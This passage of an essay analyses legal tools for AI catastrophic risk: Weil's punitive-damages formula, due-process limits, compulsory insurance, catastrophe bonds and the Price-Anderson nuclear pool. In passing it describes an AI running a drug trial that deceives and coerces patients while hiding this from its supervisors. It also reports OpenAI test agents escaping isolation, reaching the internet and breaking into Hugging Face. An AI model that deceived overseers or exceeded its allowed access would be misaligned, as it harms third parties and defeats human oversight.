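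Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part without telling its human supervisors. Some of the patients fall ill and sue. A court can easily compensate them, but the developer presumably thought the system was honest when releasing it, and could not have been sure that any dishonesty would appear in a drug trial and not in something far worse.

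### The formula

Suppose releasing the system carried a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people. At $10 million a life, the expected loss would be $80 billion. If 100 patients each suffered $100,000 of harm, they would receive $10 million in total compensation and split $80 billion in punitive damages, or $800 million each.

Not every injury is equally relevant to the catastrophic risk, so Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for each claimant's punitive award, *S*:

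*S* = *N* × (*CP* ÷ *CT*) × (*EP* ÷ *EA*)

- *N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, which is $80 billion here.
- *CP* is the claimant's own compensation, and *CT* is the total expected harm that courts can compensate.
- *EP* measures how far precautions against the claimant's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk, *EP* is 1. If they cut the risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.
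- *EA* is the average of this measure across all the compensable harm.

For example, the same system might give 100 other patients the wrong dose because of a simple arithmetic error. Preventing such errors would reduce the risk of a catastrophe less than preventing deception would.

| Group of 100 patients | Compensation | *EP* | Punitive damages for the group | For each patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
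| Deceived | $10m | 1 | $66.7bn | $667m |
| Given the wrong dose | $10m | 0.2 | $13.3bn | $133m |

The last part of the formula only divides the money among claimants. The total would still be $80 billion if *EP* were 0.01 for every patient, so a developer could owe the full amount in cases with almost no connection to the catastrophe. Weil intends the awards only for harms correlated with the larger risk, but the formula sets no minimum correlation.

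### How many small cases to expect

Weil defines *CT* as the harm expected in advance, but he also says that estimating it only requires working out how much compensable harm the system has actually done. The two figures differ if the system might never have caused a small harm.

Suppose that, before release, the system had a 10% chance of injuring the 100 deceived patients and a 90% chance of injuring nobody. The expected compensable harm was then $1 million, while the actual harm was $10 million. If the court uses the expected harm, the patients receive $800 billion. The developer's expected liability before release is 10% of this, or $80 billion, which matches the risk it took. If the court uses the actual harm, the patients receive $80 billion and the developer's expected liability is only $8 billion.

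In an example for Lawfare, Weil supposes that a system has a 0.2% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. He divides the expected loss of $2 billion among 100 injured patients, so each gets $20 million. That amount is right only if some such injury was almost certain. If it was unlikely, the award would have to be much larger, and few companies could pay it.

### Fewer warnings, same danger

Under the formula, a developer gains little from reducing small harms unless the catastrophic risk falls too. A $1 million filter might cut the number of deceived patients from 100 to 10 but leave the risk of extinction unchanged. Compensation would fall to $1 million, but the ten remaining patients would still share $80 billion in punitive damages. If retraining the system for $2 billion halved that risk, it would save $40 billion, making it a much better investment.

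But if the filter protected all 100 patients, nobody could sue. The developer would avoid the whole $80 billion for $1 million, and extinction would be as likely as before. Laboratories could easily face this temptation. Weil told Filan that when a test exposes dangerous behaviour, a laboratory can cheaply train away that particular failure, but the underlying problem would almost certainly remain. Private settlements could also keep warnings from reaching juries, though patients who knew what a jury might award would demand large sums.

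Weil accepts that this could defeat the proposal but sees no strong reason to expect it. He says the scheme needs only a high probability that each dangerous system will cause at least one small case before it causes a catastrophe. If developers expect such cases, they may take enough care that no court ever has to make an award. Even if one system gives no warning, a slightly different one might, and a developer can't be sure in advance which kind it is building. Weil would use other policies against dangers that are unlikely to give any warning.

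The incidents of 2026 support his view of how often warnings occur, since California's complaint against OpenAI cites more than 80 losses of control in testing. But punitive damages also require a claimant, and some victims don't notice an intrusion or choose not to sue. The prospect of a billion-dollar award would presumably make victims look harder for intrusions and sue more often.

It is less clear which catastrophic risks these incidents are evidence of. Better isolation of OpenAI's tests would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face and might also contain a more dangerous agent that tried to escape, but it would not stop a public model from helping a terrorist make a pathogen. A developer could therefore face a large award for the risk of an escaped agent and none for the risk of a pathogen, even if the pathogen risk were greater. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024)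 lists the difficulty of finding harms correlated with catastrophic risks among its objections to Weil's proposal.

### Asking a jury for the odds

Weil suggests using safety tests to estimate *N*. For each route to a catastrophe, one set of tests would estimate the chance that the system could take it, and another would estimate the chance that it would if it could. If both were 1 in 1,000, the chance of a catastrophe by that route would be 1 in 1 million. Adding up the chances for each route gives a minimum, because the testers will have missed some routes. They could also look for general signs of danger, such as deception and resistance to being shut down.

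Trout expects courts to improvise erratic estimates that leave out much of the available information. He would prefer a state scheme that charged developers in advance, based on expert surveys. His worry about erratic estimates seems justified. If one jury put the chance of extinction at one in a million, the bill would be $80 billion, but if another put it at one in 100 million, the bill would be $800 million. Each jury would also need to know how much harm the other claimants had suffered.

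Weil replies that any policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury is better placed than a regulator to estimate it because the jury has seen how the system failed. But his rules remove part of that advantage. *N* is the risk that a reasonable person would have seen when the developer trained or released the system, so Weil says testers should not raise their estimates just because the small harm later happened. They can still use the failure to choose which dangers to study, and a jury can use it as evidence of what the developer should have known.

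Weil argues that juries' errors matter little if they average out, but this holds only if the developer can pay the largest awards. Suppose the correct award is $80 billion, but half of juries award $8 billion and the other half $152 billion. A developer with $80 billion of assets would expect to pay only $44 billion, because it could pay only $80 billion of the larger award.

A legislature could reduce the variation by writing a simpler formula into a statute. The economist Robin Hanson proposed one that bases punitive damages on the number of items an incident meets on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil thinks weighting every item equally is arbitrary, and doubts that courts could apply the list to partial cases, such as a system that improves itself only slightly. He would accept a fixed formula if juries could estimate its inputs reliably, but doesn't think anyone has such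 a formula yet.

Trout's other practical objection is that developers may find good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety research. An expert witness who persuades a jury to halve its estimate of the risk saves the developer as much money as research that actually halves the risk. The witness costs less, and the research saves money only if the jury believes it worked.

Developers may also avoid finding out how dangerous their models are. Ramakrishnan warns in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that tort liability in general discourages them from investigating and disclosing new risks. Weil's formula could make this worse. A test that raised a developer's estimate of the risk from one in 10 million to one in a million would be evidence for raising the award from $8 billion to $80 billion. Weil would count what the developer should have known as well as what it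 knew, but a claimant would struggle to prove what a test would have found if nobody ran it.

### Malice and recklessness

American courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which are much worse than ordinary carelessness. California also requires clear and convincing evidence and, when the defendant is a company, proof that a senior manager was involved. A victim of the July break-in would have struggled to meet that test because, by OpenAI's account, the leaders who dealt with the earlier security incident didn't realize what the agents' messages meant.

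Weil would drop the requirement, even in strict liability cases. He thinks punitive damages are justified mainly because compensation alone sometimes deters too little, which can happen when nobody was reckless. Shavell and another economist, Mitchell Polinsky, had already argued that damages should rise when wrongdoers often escape liability. If only one victim in four could successfully sue, each successful claimant would receive damages equal to four times their harm. Courts haven't adopted that rule either.

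One reason may be that many judges and scholars see punitive damages as a way for society to express disapproval. On that view, it makes no sense to punish a developer that took every reasonable precaution. The award Weil proposes is closer to a charge for taking a risk than to a punishment, and it might have been easier to defend under another name.

Wrongful death law creates a further problem because damages leave out what a life was worth to the person who died. After a quick and painless human extinction, no relatives would be left with losses of their own, so a court that followed the rules strictly would value the harm at zero. Weil doubts that any court would go that far, but he recommends changing the statutes.

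### The Supreme Court's limits

State courts and legislatures can remove the malice requirement, but they can't override the US Constitution, which forbids taking property without due process of law. The Supreme Court has limited punitive damages on this ground in three important cases.

In *BMW v Gore* (1996), an Alabama doctor sued BMW for selling him a new car without telling him it had been repainted. The jury awarded him $4,000 in compensation and $4 million in punitive damages. The state's highest court reduced the punitive damages to $2 million, but the US Supreme Court held that even this was grossly excessive. It told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio between the punitive damages and the harm, and the civil penalties for similar conduct.

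*State Farm v Campbell* (2003) made the ratio of punitive damages to compensation more important. The Court rejected a punitive award of $145 million against an insurer where compensation was $1 million, and said few awards far above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. At nine times compensation, the 100 patients in the clinical trial could receive $900,000 each in punitive damages, or $90 million in total. Weil's formula would give them $80 billion, 8,000 times their compensation.

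The Court has sometimes accepted much higher ratios. In 1993 it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, and several justices pointed to the far larger loss that the defendant's scheme could have caused. That reasoning seems to support Weil, since the awards he proposes are also based on harm that could have happened.

*Philip Morris v Williams* (2007) makes it much less helpful. A jury had awarded a smoker's widow $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people who are not part of the case, although it may consider their harm when judging how reprehensible the conduct was. The Court added that the relevant potential harm is harm to the claimant. In the extinction example, each patient's expected loss is a millionth of $10 million, or $10. Almost all of the $80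 billion is expected loss to people who are not suing.

Trout objects that Weil's proposal is an unprecedented use of punitive damages, may violate due process, and would require a change across tort law. Weil largely agrees that courts are unlikely to make the change. He thinks a statute might satisfy the Constitution because it would give developers fair notice of what they could owe. A statute could also set a large civil penalty for creating a catastrophic risk, which would help because *Gore* requires courts to compare punitive damages with the civil penalties for similar misconduct. But notice doesn't solve the problem in *Williams*, since the award would still be for harm to people outside the case.

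Weil also suggests sending part of each award to a fund for AI safety. A legislature could instead have the state collect the entire sum as a penalty for near misses. The rules on punitive damages would then not apply directly, though the constitutional ban on excessive fines would. This looks more promising than asking a jury to award $800 million to each patient, but courts would probably strike down a penalty that wasn't far smaller than $80 billion.

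### More than the company owns

Even if the award were constitutional, a court could not collect more than the developer is able to pay. A developer with $10 billion of assets would lose everything once the chance of extinction passed 1 in 8 million, so it would pay no more for making its system more dangerous than that. A developer able to pay $1.5 trillion would reach its limit at about 1 in 53,000. At a 1% chance, the award would be $800 trillion, several times the world's yearly output.

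The proposal therefore works best for rich developers and very small risks. For larger risks it still improves on compensation alone, because a developer that would otherwise owe $10 million for the failed trial could lose the whole company. But that prospect would also give the developer a stronger reason to put its most dangerous work into a subsidiary with few assets.

Courts would also have to decide which risks are too large to compensate. Weil's paper used a threshold of $1 trillion, but he told Filan that he understood insurance policies to cover at most about $10 billion. He would start with a low threshold and raise it for a developer that could show it had more insurance. With a $10 billion threshold, the $80 billion award in the example would itself be too large to collect.

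### Whether anyone has adopted it

No court or legislature appears to have adopted Weil's formula. By 2024, Weil was discussing parts of his proposals with state legislators, and Harvard College (2026) advertised a February talk in which he would present the punitive damages alongside strict liability and compulsory insurance. According to Ramakrishnan, the *Oregon Law Review* is due to publish the paper in 2027, retitled *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Unlike Weil's formula, the ARCH Act imposes strict liability only after a catastrophe has happened.

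Weil told Filan that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue, apart from a few laws such as those on wrongful death. He hopes that if politicians begin to consider banning the largest models, making developers pay for risk will seem moderate by comparison. He expects compulsory insurance to be easier to pass.

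## Compulsory insurance, bonds and guarantees

A legislature can make a developer prove, before training or releasing a model, that money will be available for damages. Lawyers call this proof financial security, and governments already require it of drivers, oil companies and nuclear operators. All forms help victims, but only some also give the developer a new reason to be careful.

### Who loses money first

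The forms differ mainly in who loses money when victims claim.

| Form | How it works | Who loses money first |
|---|---|---|
| Liability insurance | An insurer charges a yearly premium and pays victims up to a limit | The developer up to a small deductible, then the insurer |
| Surety bond | A surety company pays if the developer doesn't, then demands the money back | The developer, or the surety if the developer cannot repay |
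| Letter of credit | A bank pays on demand, then demands the money back | The developer, or the bank if the developer cannot repay |
| Deposit | The developer hands cash or safe investments to a trustee or agency | The developer |
| Parent-company guarantee | A parent promises to pay what its subsidiary cannot | The subsidiary, then the parent |
| Self-insurance | The developer shows that it has enough assets, or sets money aside in a "captive", an insurer that it owns | The developer |
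| Catastrophe bond | Investors put up money in advance and forfeit it if a defined disaster happens | The investors |

An insurer bears the loss itself, so it has a reason to find out which models are dangerous and charge more for them. A surety company expects the developer to repay it, so it mostly needs to know whether the developer will be able to do so. A rich developer with a dangerous model might therefore get a surety bond cheaply.

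The amount of any insurance, bond or guarantee has to match the possible harm. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense (2025), an American budget watchdog, the minimum bond for all of an oil company's wells on federal land in one state is $500,000, though the government can ask for more. At an average clean-up cost of $71,000 a well, the minimum bond pays to clean up seven wells, however many the company has.

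Deposits are the safest form of security for victims, but they are expensive. If a developer could earn 10% a year by investing the money in its business, a $10 billion deposit costs it $1 billion a year, less any interest the deposit earns. A parent company's guarantee costs almost nothing and would stop a developer from running its riskiest tests through a subsidiary with no assets, but it is worth little if the same disaster ruins the parent. A well-funded captive insurer keeps some money separate, but nobody outside the company checks the risk.

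Insurance can also spare victims from competing with a bankrupt developer's other creditors. In the earlier bankruptcy example, victims owed $100 billion received about $14 billion. A $14 billion policy that paid them directly would have roughly doubled what they received. The law would have to require the insurer to pay even if the developer had been reckless or had broken the policy's terms. Many countries' car insurance laws make insurers pay victims in such cases, and the insurers can then seek the money from the driver.

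### Minimum assets or compulsory insurance

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares two remedies for companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause. The state can ban anyone with too few assets from the activity, or require everyone to have insurance and assets that together reach a set amount.

A minimum asset requirement keeps out the operators with the least to lose, but it also keeps out some whose work is worth more than the harm it is expected to cause. In one of Shavell's examples, with the amounts read as millions of dollars, each operator has a 10% chance of causing $100 million of harm, however careful it is. Two-thirds of operators gain $5 million from the activity and one-third gain $15 million. The expected harm from each operator is $10 million, so only those that gain $15 million should operate.

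Operators in the first group each gain $5 million, so the state has to require $50 million of assets to keep them out. A 10% chance of losing less than that would cost them less than they gain. But the requirement also excludes every worthwhile operator with less than $50 million. If the state instead requires assets and insurance totaling $100 million, each operator bears an expected cost of $10 million. The first group then drops out, and any worthwhile operator that can pay a $10 million premium stays in.

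Compulsory insurance can also lead people to take more care. Someone with $100,000 in assets who might cause $1 million of harm gains only $100 from cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. If he has to buy $500,000 of cover, the same precaution takes $500 off his premium. This works only if the insurer can see the precaution and lowers the premium to reflect it.

Compulsory insurance can make operators less careful when the insurer cannot observe their precautions. Suppose a precaution costs $2.49 million and cuts the chance of an accident from 15% to 10%. An operator with $50 million to lose takes the precaution because it reduces the operator's expected loss by $2.5 million. If the operator must first pay $5 million for insurance, it has only $45 million left to lose. The precaution then reduces its expected loss by only $2.25 million, so the operator no longer takes it. A minimum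 asset requirement does not have this effect on the operators that meet it, so either remedy can be better, depending on what insurers can observe.

In the running AI example, a developer with $10 billion can spend $500 million a year on precautions that cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The table assumes that the insurer sees the precautions and charges a premium equal to its expected loss. The larger figures are rounded.

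| Insurance cover | Yearly saving on the premium | Yearly saving on the developer's own expected losses | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50m | $0.5m | $100m | $100.5m |
| $300m | $3m | $100m | $103m |
| $10bn | $100m | $100m | $200m |
| $40bn | $400m | $100m | $500m |
| $90bn | $900m | $100m | $1bn |

With a $50 million policy, taking the precautions lowers the developer's yearly premium by half a million dollars, a thousandth of what they cost. The precautions begin to pay for themselves only at about $40 billion of cover. If the insurer couldn't tell whether the developer had taken them, no amount of cover would make them pay for themselves. A $40 billion policy would then cost $800 million a year either way and leave the developer with $9.2 billion to lose, so the precautions would save it only $92 million.

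An insurer that cannot see the precautions could still affect whether the developer runs the model. The model earns $1.2 billion a year and, without the precautions, causes $2 billion of expected harm. If the law required insurance and assets of $100 billion, the developer would have to bear that $2 billion and would shut the model down.

Shavell also thinks compulsory security tends to be undesirable when the likely victims are a company's own customers, because they can protect themselves to some extent by paying less for a product they know to be risky. This favours limiting an AI insurance requirement to harm to third parties. In *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, Kim and Koh adapted Shavell's model to precautions that reduce the size of an accident but not its probability, such as an emergency shutdown system. They find that banning judgment-proof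 operators completely can then be the best policy.

### Texas oil wells

A 2001 Texas law required oil and gas producers to buy private cover for damage beyond their own assets. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, insurers set the price based on each driller's finances and safety record. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the state's records to compare how producers responded.

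Small producers' environmental results improved substantially and their output fell. Most of the lost output moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Some high-cost production, which may have done more harm than good, stopped. Both effects in Shavell's model seem to be present, although part of the improvement came from dangerous companies producing less rather than companies taking more care.

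A similar AI law would probably also move business to the largest developers. The cost of assessing a company raises the price of cover above the expected loss, and this burden is heaviest for small companies. Moving business to large developers may be acceptable for models that could cause a catastrophe, but it would be a poor result if a small, careful company left the market only because insurers found it too expensive to assess.

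### Michigan fuel tanks

*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) provides the best evidence that insurers' prices can prevent accidents. In 1988 the US government began requiring owners of underground fuel tanks, mostly petrol stations, to have at least $1 million of cover for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds that paid for clean-ups and typically charged owners about $100 a tank, whether the tank was new or rusting.

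By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax and continued, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so tank owners there had to buy private insurance from July 1995. Yin and colleagues compared leaks in the three states over 14 years, using records of about 236,000 tanks. After the change, the share of Michigan sites with leaks fell by more than 20% relative to the other two states. Over eight years, this meant more than 3,000 fewer leaks and a saving of about $400 million in clean-up costs.

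Insurance prices gave owners a financial reason to choose double-walled tanks. One insurer charged $185 a year to cover a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for one of the oldest single-walled tanks. Over thirty years, a double wall saved an owner more than $5,300 in premiums, in today's money, and added at most $3,000 to the price of the tank. Another insurer refused to cover a typical bare steel system from 1975.

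Owners with private insurance could have hidden more leaks, since a leak raised their premium. Yin and colleagues think this unlikely, because inspectors usually find a leak eventually and concealing one can cost $11,000 a day. Federal technical standards also tightened during the period, but they applied in all three states.

The study compares insurance priced by risk with insurance at a flat price. It doesn't compare insurance with no insurance, so it can't show that a mandate would make an uninsured AI developer safer. But it supports Shavell's point that the premium has to reflect the precautions the insured takes. Fuel tanks are unusually well suited to insurance because anyone can check a tank's age and walls, and thousands of leaks show how much these matter. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue on theoretical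 grounds that insurance is preferable for such tanks because small firms can escape fines by going bankrupt, and they ignore orders to manage their risks.

### Deepwater Horizon

Legislators can also set the required amount far too low. Under the Oil Pollution Act, which Congress passed in 1990 after the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill, companies responsible for an offshore well are strictly liable for spills and must show financial security. In federal waters, the required amount rose with the size of the worst spill the well could cause, from $35 million to a maximum of $150 million. A company could meet the requirement by showing that it had enough assets of its own.

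On 20 April 2010 a blowout destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and released millions of barrels of oil. By 2018 BP, which ran the well, put its costs at about $65 billion, including fines. That was more than 400 times the largest amount of security the government could have demanded.

BP could pay because it was worth around $180 billion before the spill and still had oil to sell afterwards. A company that drilled the same well with only the required $150 million could have paid less than 0.25% of the cost. BP also claimed on the rig owner's policies, which totalled $750 million, but in 2015 the Supreme Court of Texas held that they did not cover BP for this spill.

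The risk of losing tens of billions of dollars did not make BP careful enough before the Deepwater Horizon spill. A federal judge found in 2014 that it had been grossly negligent. An outside insurer with $20 billion at stake might have insisted on better tests of the well, but BP had largely insured itself.

### What insurers will cover

An AI developer that wanted $40 billion of liability insurance in late 2026 could not buy it. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by Hindustan Times, that the largest developers are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". The German reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the think tank CSIS, puts the limits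 of specialist AI policies at $25 million to $50 million. It cites an October 2025 report that OpenAI was covered for up to $300 million for emerging AI risks.

General business policies are becoming less useful too. Most neither explicitly include nor exclude AI, so a court might decide that they cover it. But Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026 and is considering more for AI agents. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions that year, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. One insurer's proposed wording would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Insurers don't have to use these exclusions, and AIG says it has no current plans to. Marsh, a large insurance broker, opposes them and says it will send clients to other insurers if theirs impose them.

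Insurers are understandably cautious about covering AI. They can usually survive large claims because their customers have accidents at different times, but a fault in one widely used model could harm thousands of their customers at once. They also have no typical loss on which to base their prices. One airline had to pay 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot gave wrong advice, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case.

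Insurers may not yet know how to price AI risk, so the shortage of cover doesn't prove that AI is too dangerous to insure. But while the shortage lasts, requiring tens of billions of dollars of insurance would in effect ban the models concerned, unless the legislature also accepted other forms of security. It could count a developer's own assets, as Shavell's rule does. Regulators should then count only assets likely to keep their value after an accident, such as cash and government bonds, and not a developer's $1.5 trillion market value.

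### The European Parliament's scheme

In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a law that combined strict liability with compulsory insurance. Operators of high-risk AI systems would have been liable for harm even if they had taken every precaution and the system had acted on its own, unless an event beyond anyone's control caused it. They would also have had to carry insurance covering the amounts they could owe. An "operator" could be the company that used the system or the one that ran it in the background.

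An operator would have owed at most €2 million for deaths and injuries and €1 million for property damage and certain other losses. Everyone harmed by the same operation of a system would have shared those sums, so the families of the 120 patients in the hospital example would have received less than €17,000 each.

Such limits make the insurance easy to buy, and the scheme might have worked well for accidents such as a delivery robot knocking down a pedestrian. But it would have done almost nothing to deter a catastrophe, because the operator's liability would have been the same for two deaths as for two thousand. The Commission did not adopt the scheme, and the AI Liability Directive it proposed two years later did not require insurance.

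### Cover that rises with a model's capabilities

Weil's 2024 article on tort law proposed that the minimum insurance cover should rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. For example, a law could require $1 billion for a model that gives no useful help with weapons and $20 billion for one that could guide a beginner through making a pathogen. This would give developers a reason to remove the dangerous capability or delay the release.

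*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil 2026) presents compulsory insurance as an alternative to bills under which developers hire licensed private auditors. An auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis, whereas an insurer that is too lenient has to pay claims. Policies would cover the whole company for a year at a time. The insurer would reassess the risk whenever the developer began a new frontier training run, published a model's weights or found capabilities beyond those already tested.

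Weil thinks the government could run this system without expertise in AI, because it would only set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent. That seems too optimistic if the minimum depends on what a model can do. Someone has to decide whether a model could guide a beginner, and a $19 billion difference in cover would give the developer a strong reason to dispute the decision.

Weil also expects competition to keep premiums accurate for reasonably likely harms, since underpricing costs the insurer money. An insurer that underprices rarer harms may not find out for a long time. If an accident has a 1% chance of happening each year, an insurer that charges half the right price still has a 90% chance of paying no claim in ten years. Its managers may have collected their bonuses and left before a claim arrives. Weil accepts that premiums won't reflect the most extreme risks, because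 an insurer can go bankrupt too. For those risks, he would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones.

### Catastrophe bonds

Insurance companies already use catastrophe bonds to pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Weil and Reti, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes the same for AI. A developer would set up a separate legal entity to sell the bond, and the entity would keep the investors' money in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors a yearly return, called a coupon. If a defined disaster happened, the entity would release some or all of the money to pay for the harm, and the investors would lose that amount.

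Likely buyers are hedge funds, specialist catastrophe funds and other large investors that can assess unusual risks and afford to lose their whole investment. Such investors like catastrophe bonds partly because a hurricane has little effect on share prices. An AI disaster, however, would probably send technology shares down on the same day. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against those shares.

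The trigger for payment is the hardest part to design. Paying only after a court awards damages is accurate but could take years. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a large amount of computing power, is quick but may not match the harm. That trigger would release the money even if the event hurt nobody, but not if a terrorist used a public model to make a pathogen. A trigger based on the whole industry's losses avoids arguments about which developer was responsible, but weakens each developer's reason to be careful. Reti and Weil favour a combination, such as setting the money aside after a technical failure and paying it out once a court confirms liability.

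Reti and Weil assume that investors in the bonds would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want a further four to six times that for taking such an uncertain risk, so the coupon would be 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could raise about $350 million to $500 million. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years. The coupon would also depend on an independent index of each developer's safety practices.

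The high coupon strengthens the developer's incentive to take care. Suppose the index could detect the developer's $500 million of precautions, and investors wanted a coupon of six times the expected loss. Halving the risk would cut the coupon from 12% to 6%, saving $30 million a year on a $500 million bond. The premium on an ordinary policy of that size, priced at the expected loss, would fall by only $5 million. The bond would have to be about $8 billion for the coupon savings alone to cover the cost of the precautions. That is far less than $40 billion, but still more than Reti and Weil expect the whole market to raise.

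Few developers would use the bonds voluntarily, because they would pay $60 million a year for protection with an expected value of $10 million. Reti and Weil suggest that regulators could make the bonds compulsory. They add that if no investors bought them, that would suggest the risk was higher than developers had assumed. It could equally mean that investors did not know how to estimate the risk.

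### Whether insurers would supervise developers

Supporters of compulsory insurance hope that insurers will inspect developers, set safety standards and refuse to cover the worst risks. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that they will, because insurers tried to do this for cybersecurity and achieved little. Companies rarely had to report attacks, so insurers lacked data. Insurers did not anticipate the surge in ransomware attacks in 2019 and 2020, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled.

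Most cyber insurers assessed customers with long questionnaires that missed important technical details. Insurers avoided closer inspection partly because customers might have switched to a less demanding competitor. Premiums depended mainly on a company's revenue and industry, so better security earned little or no discount. Insurers often didn't know which safeguards worked, and the lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes kept the findings out of the records in case of a lawsuit. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI risks to be even harder to assess, and would prefer that governments require developers to report risks and incidents.

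In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) replies that cyber insurance has improved. Insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on some basic safeguards, such as requiring more than a password to log in. AI insurers could also test a model by attacking it, which is much cheaper and safer than attacking a reactor to test it. Even a crude premium based on a company's size discourages excessive activity. Trout works for an AI insurance company, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but the point about crude premiums follows from Shavell's model.

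His best historical example is nuclear power. He reports that by the 1970s, insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 per year of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right. A government study had put it at 1 in 20,000. If the two figures describe the same kind of accident, the insurers' estimate was far more accurate, even though they had very little data.

Trout doesn't expect good supervision to happen by itself, so he would require cover specifically for catastrophes, where he thinks market pressure is weakest. He would also ban developers from meeting the requirement with a captive that insures only its parent, since a subsidiary is unlikely to refuse cover to its owner. CSIS reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have explored captives.

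Trout also wants developers to be liable even when they are not at fault, so that an insurer gains less by hiding evidence of carelessness and more by preventing accidents. The insurer could still save money by disputing whether the model caused the harm, which is one reason he agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff that developers should have to report incidents.

An insurer's incentive to supervise a developer also depends on the size of the policy. If the yearly chance of a disaster is 2%, an insurer with a $50 million policy expects to lose $1 million a year, so it would never spend $5 million on inspectors. With a $10 billion policy, halving the chance would save it an expected $100 million a year, and a $20 million team inside the developer's offices would be worth paying for. The AI policies on sale in 2026 are too small to create this incentive, so they can't show whether insurers would make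 good supervisors.

Insurers could probably assess some AI risks better than others. An inspector could check whether a developor had cut its hacking tests off from the internet almost as easily as they could check the age of a fuel tank. OpenAI's agents had reached the internet weeks before they broke into Hugging Face, and an insurer with access to the logs might have noticed. It is much harder to judge whether a new model would help someone make a pathogen, or whether its good behaviour in tests will last. An insurer would know no more about those questions than the developer's own researchers, so Schwarcz and Wolff's doubts seem justified there.

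If a law imposed Trout's conditions by requiring large policies and banning captive insurers, developers would also have nowhere to buy the cover in the current market. He proposes that developers form a jointly owned insurer or, if they won't, that the government make insurance companies provide the cover together.

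## Caps, exemptions, industry pools and state backstops

The American nuclear industry faced a similar shortage of insurance in the 1950s. Private insurers together offered about $60 million of liability cover per plant, and companies were unwilling to build reactors without protection against larger claims. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government money and capped total liability for an accident at $560 million. Congress has since replaced the government's money with the industry's, and in 2024 it extended the act to the end of 2065. Several plans to cover AI catastrophes borrow from the act.

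### Price-Anderson layer by layer

The first layer is private insurance. The owner of a large nuclear plant must have $500 million of cover for each site, and buys this cover from a pool of insurers called American Nuclear Insurers (ANI).

If an accident uses up that money, the owners of all the country's large reactors pay for the second layer, even if they had nothing to do with the accident. Each owes the same amount per reactor, up to about $158 million, with no more than about $25 million due in any one year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission last adjusted these figures for inflation in 2023. With about 95 reactors, the second layer can raise $15 billion. Owners may also owe a 5% surcharge for legal costs, which brings the total for both layers to about $16 billion.

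If an accident caused $10 billion of damage, ANI would pay the first $500 million and reactor owners would share the remaining $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor. A company with 20 reactors would owe $2 billion, which it could spread over five years. No accident has yet reached this second layer.

Liability is capped at the total amount in the two layers. A victim could still sue the maker of a faulty valve, but the money would come from the same two layers, and the cap would still apply. TEPCO has paid roughly four times the cap in compensation for Fukushima.

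If damages exceed the cap, the act commits Congress to review the accident and do whatever it finds necessary to compensate the public in full. The president must propose a plan within 90 days of a court's finding that the money may run out. Congress could spend taxpayers' money or charge the industry more. But one Congress cannot bind the next, so victims would depend on a political promise. The Supreme Court still gave weight to that promise in 1978, when it upheld the cap against a challenge from people who lived near planned reactors.

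### The cap as a subsidy

Critics say that a cap gives reactor owners free insurance against the worst accidents, at the expense of victims or taxpayers. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The industry's expected liability for that reactor is $1 million a year without a cap and $160,000 with a $16 billion cap, so the cap saves the industry $840,000 a year.

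Nobody knows the true probability, so estimates of the subsidy vary widely. Two economists estimated it at about $22 million per reactor a year in 1990, a published correction reduced that to $2.3 million in 1998, and the Congressional Budget Office's figure was $600,000 in 2008.

The second layer also does little to punish a careless owner, who pays the same amount per reactor as every other owner. In a $16 billion accident, a company with one reactor would pay about 1% of the bill. In the 1978 case, the Supreme Court said that a careless owner could also lose its plant and go bankrupt, and that the cap left the licensing rules as strict as before. Both points are fair, but the first would be true without any liability law, and the second depends on a good regulator, whereas AI developers in the United States do not need a licence to train a model.

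### Whether the owners police each other

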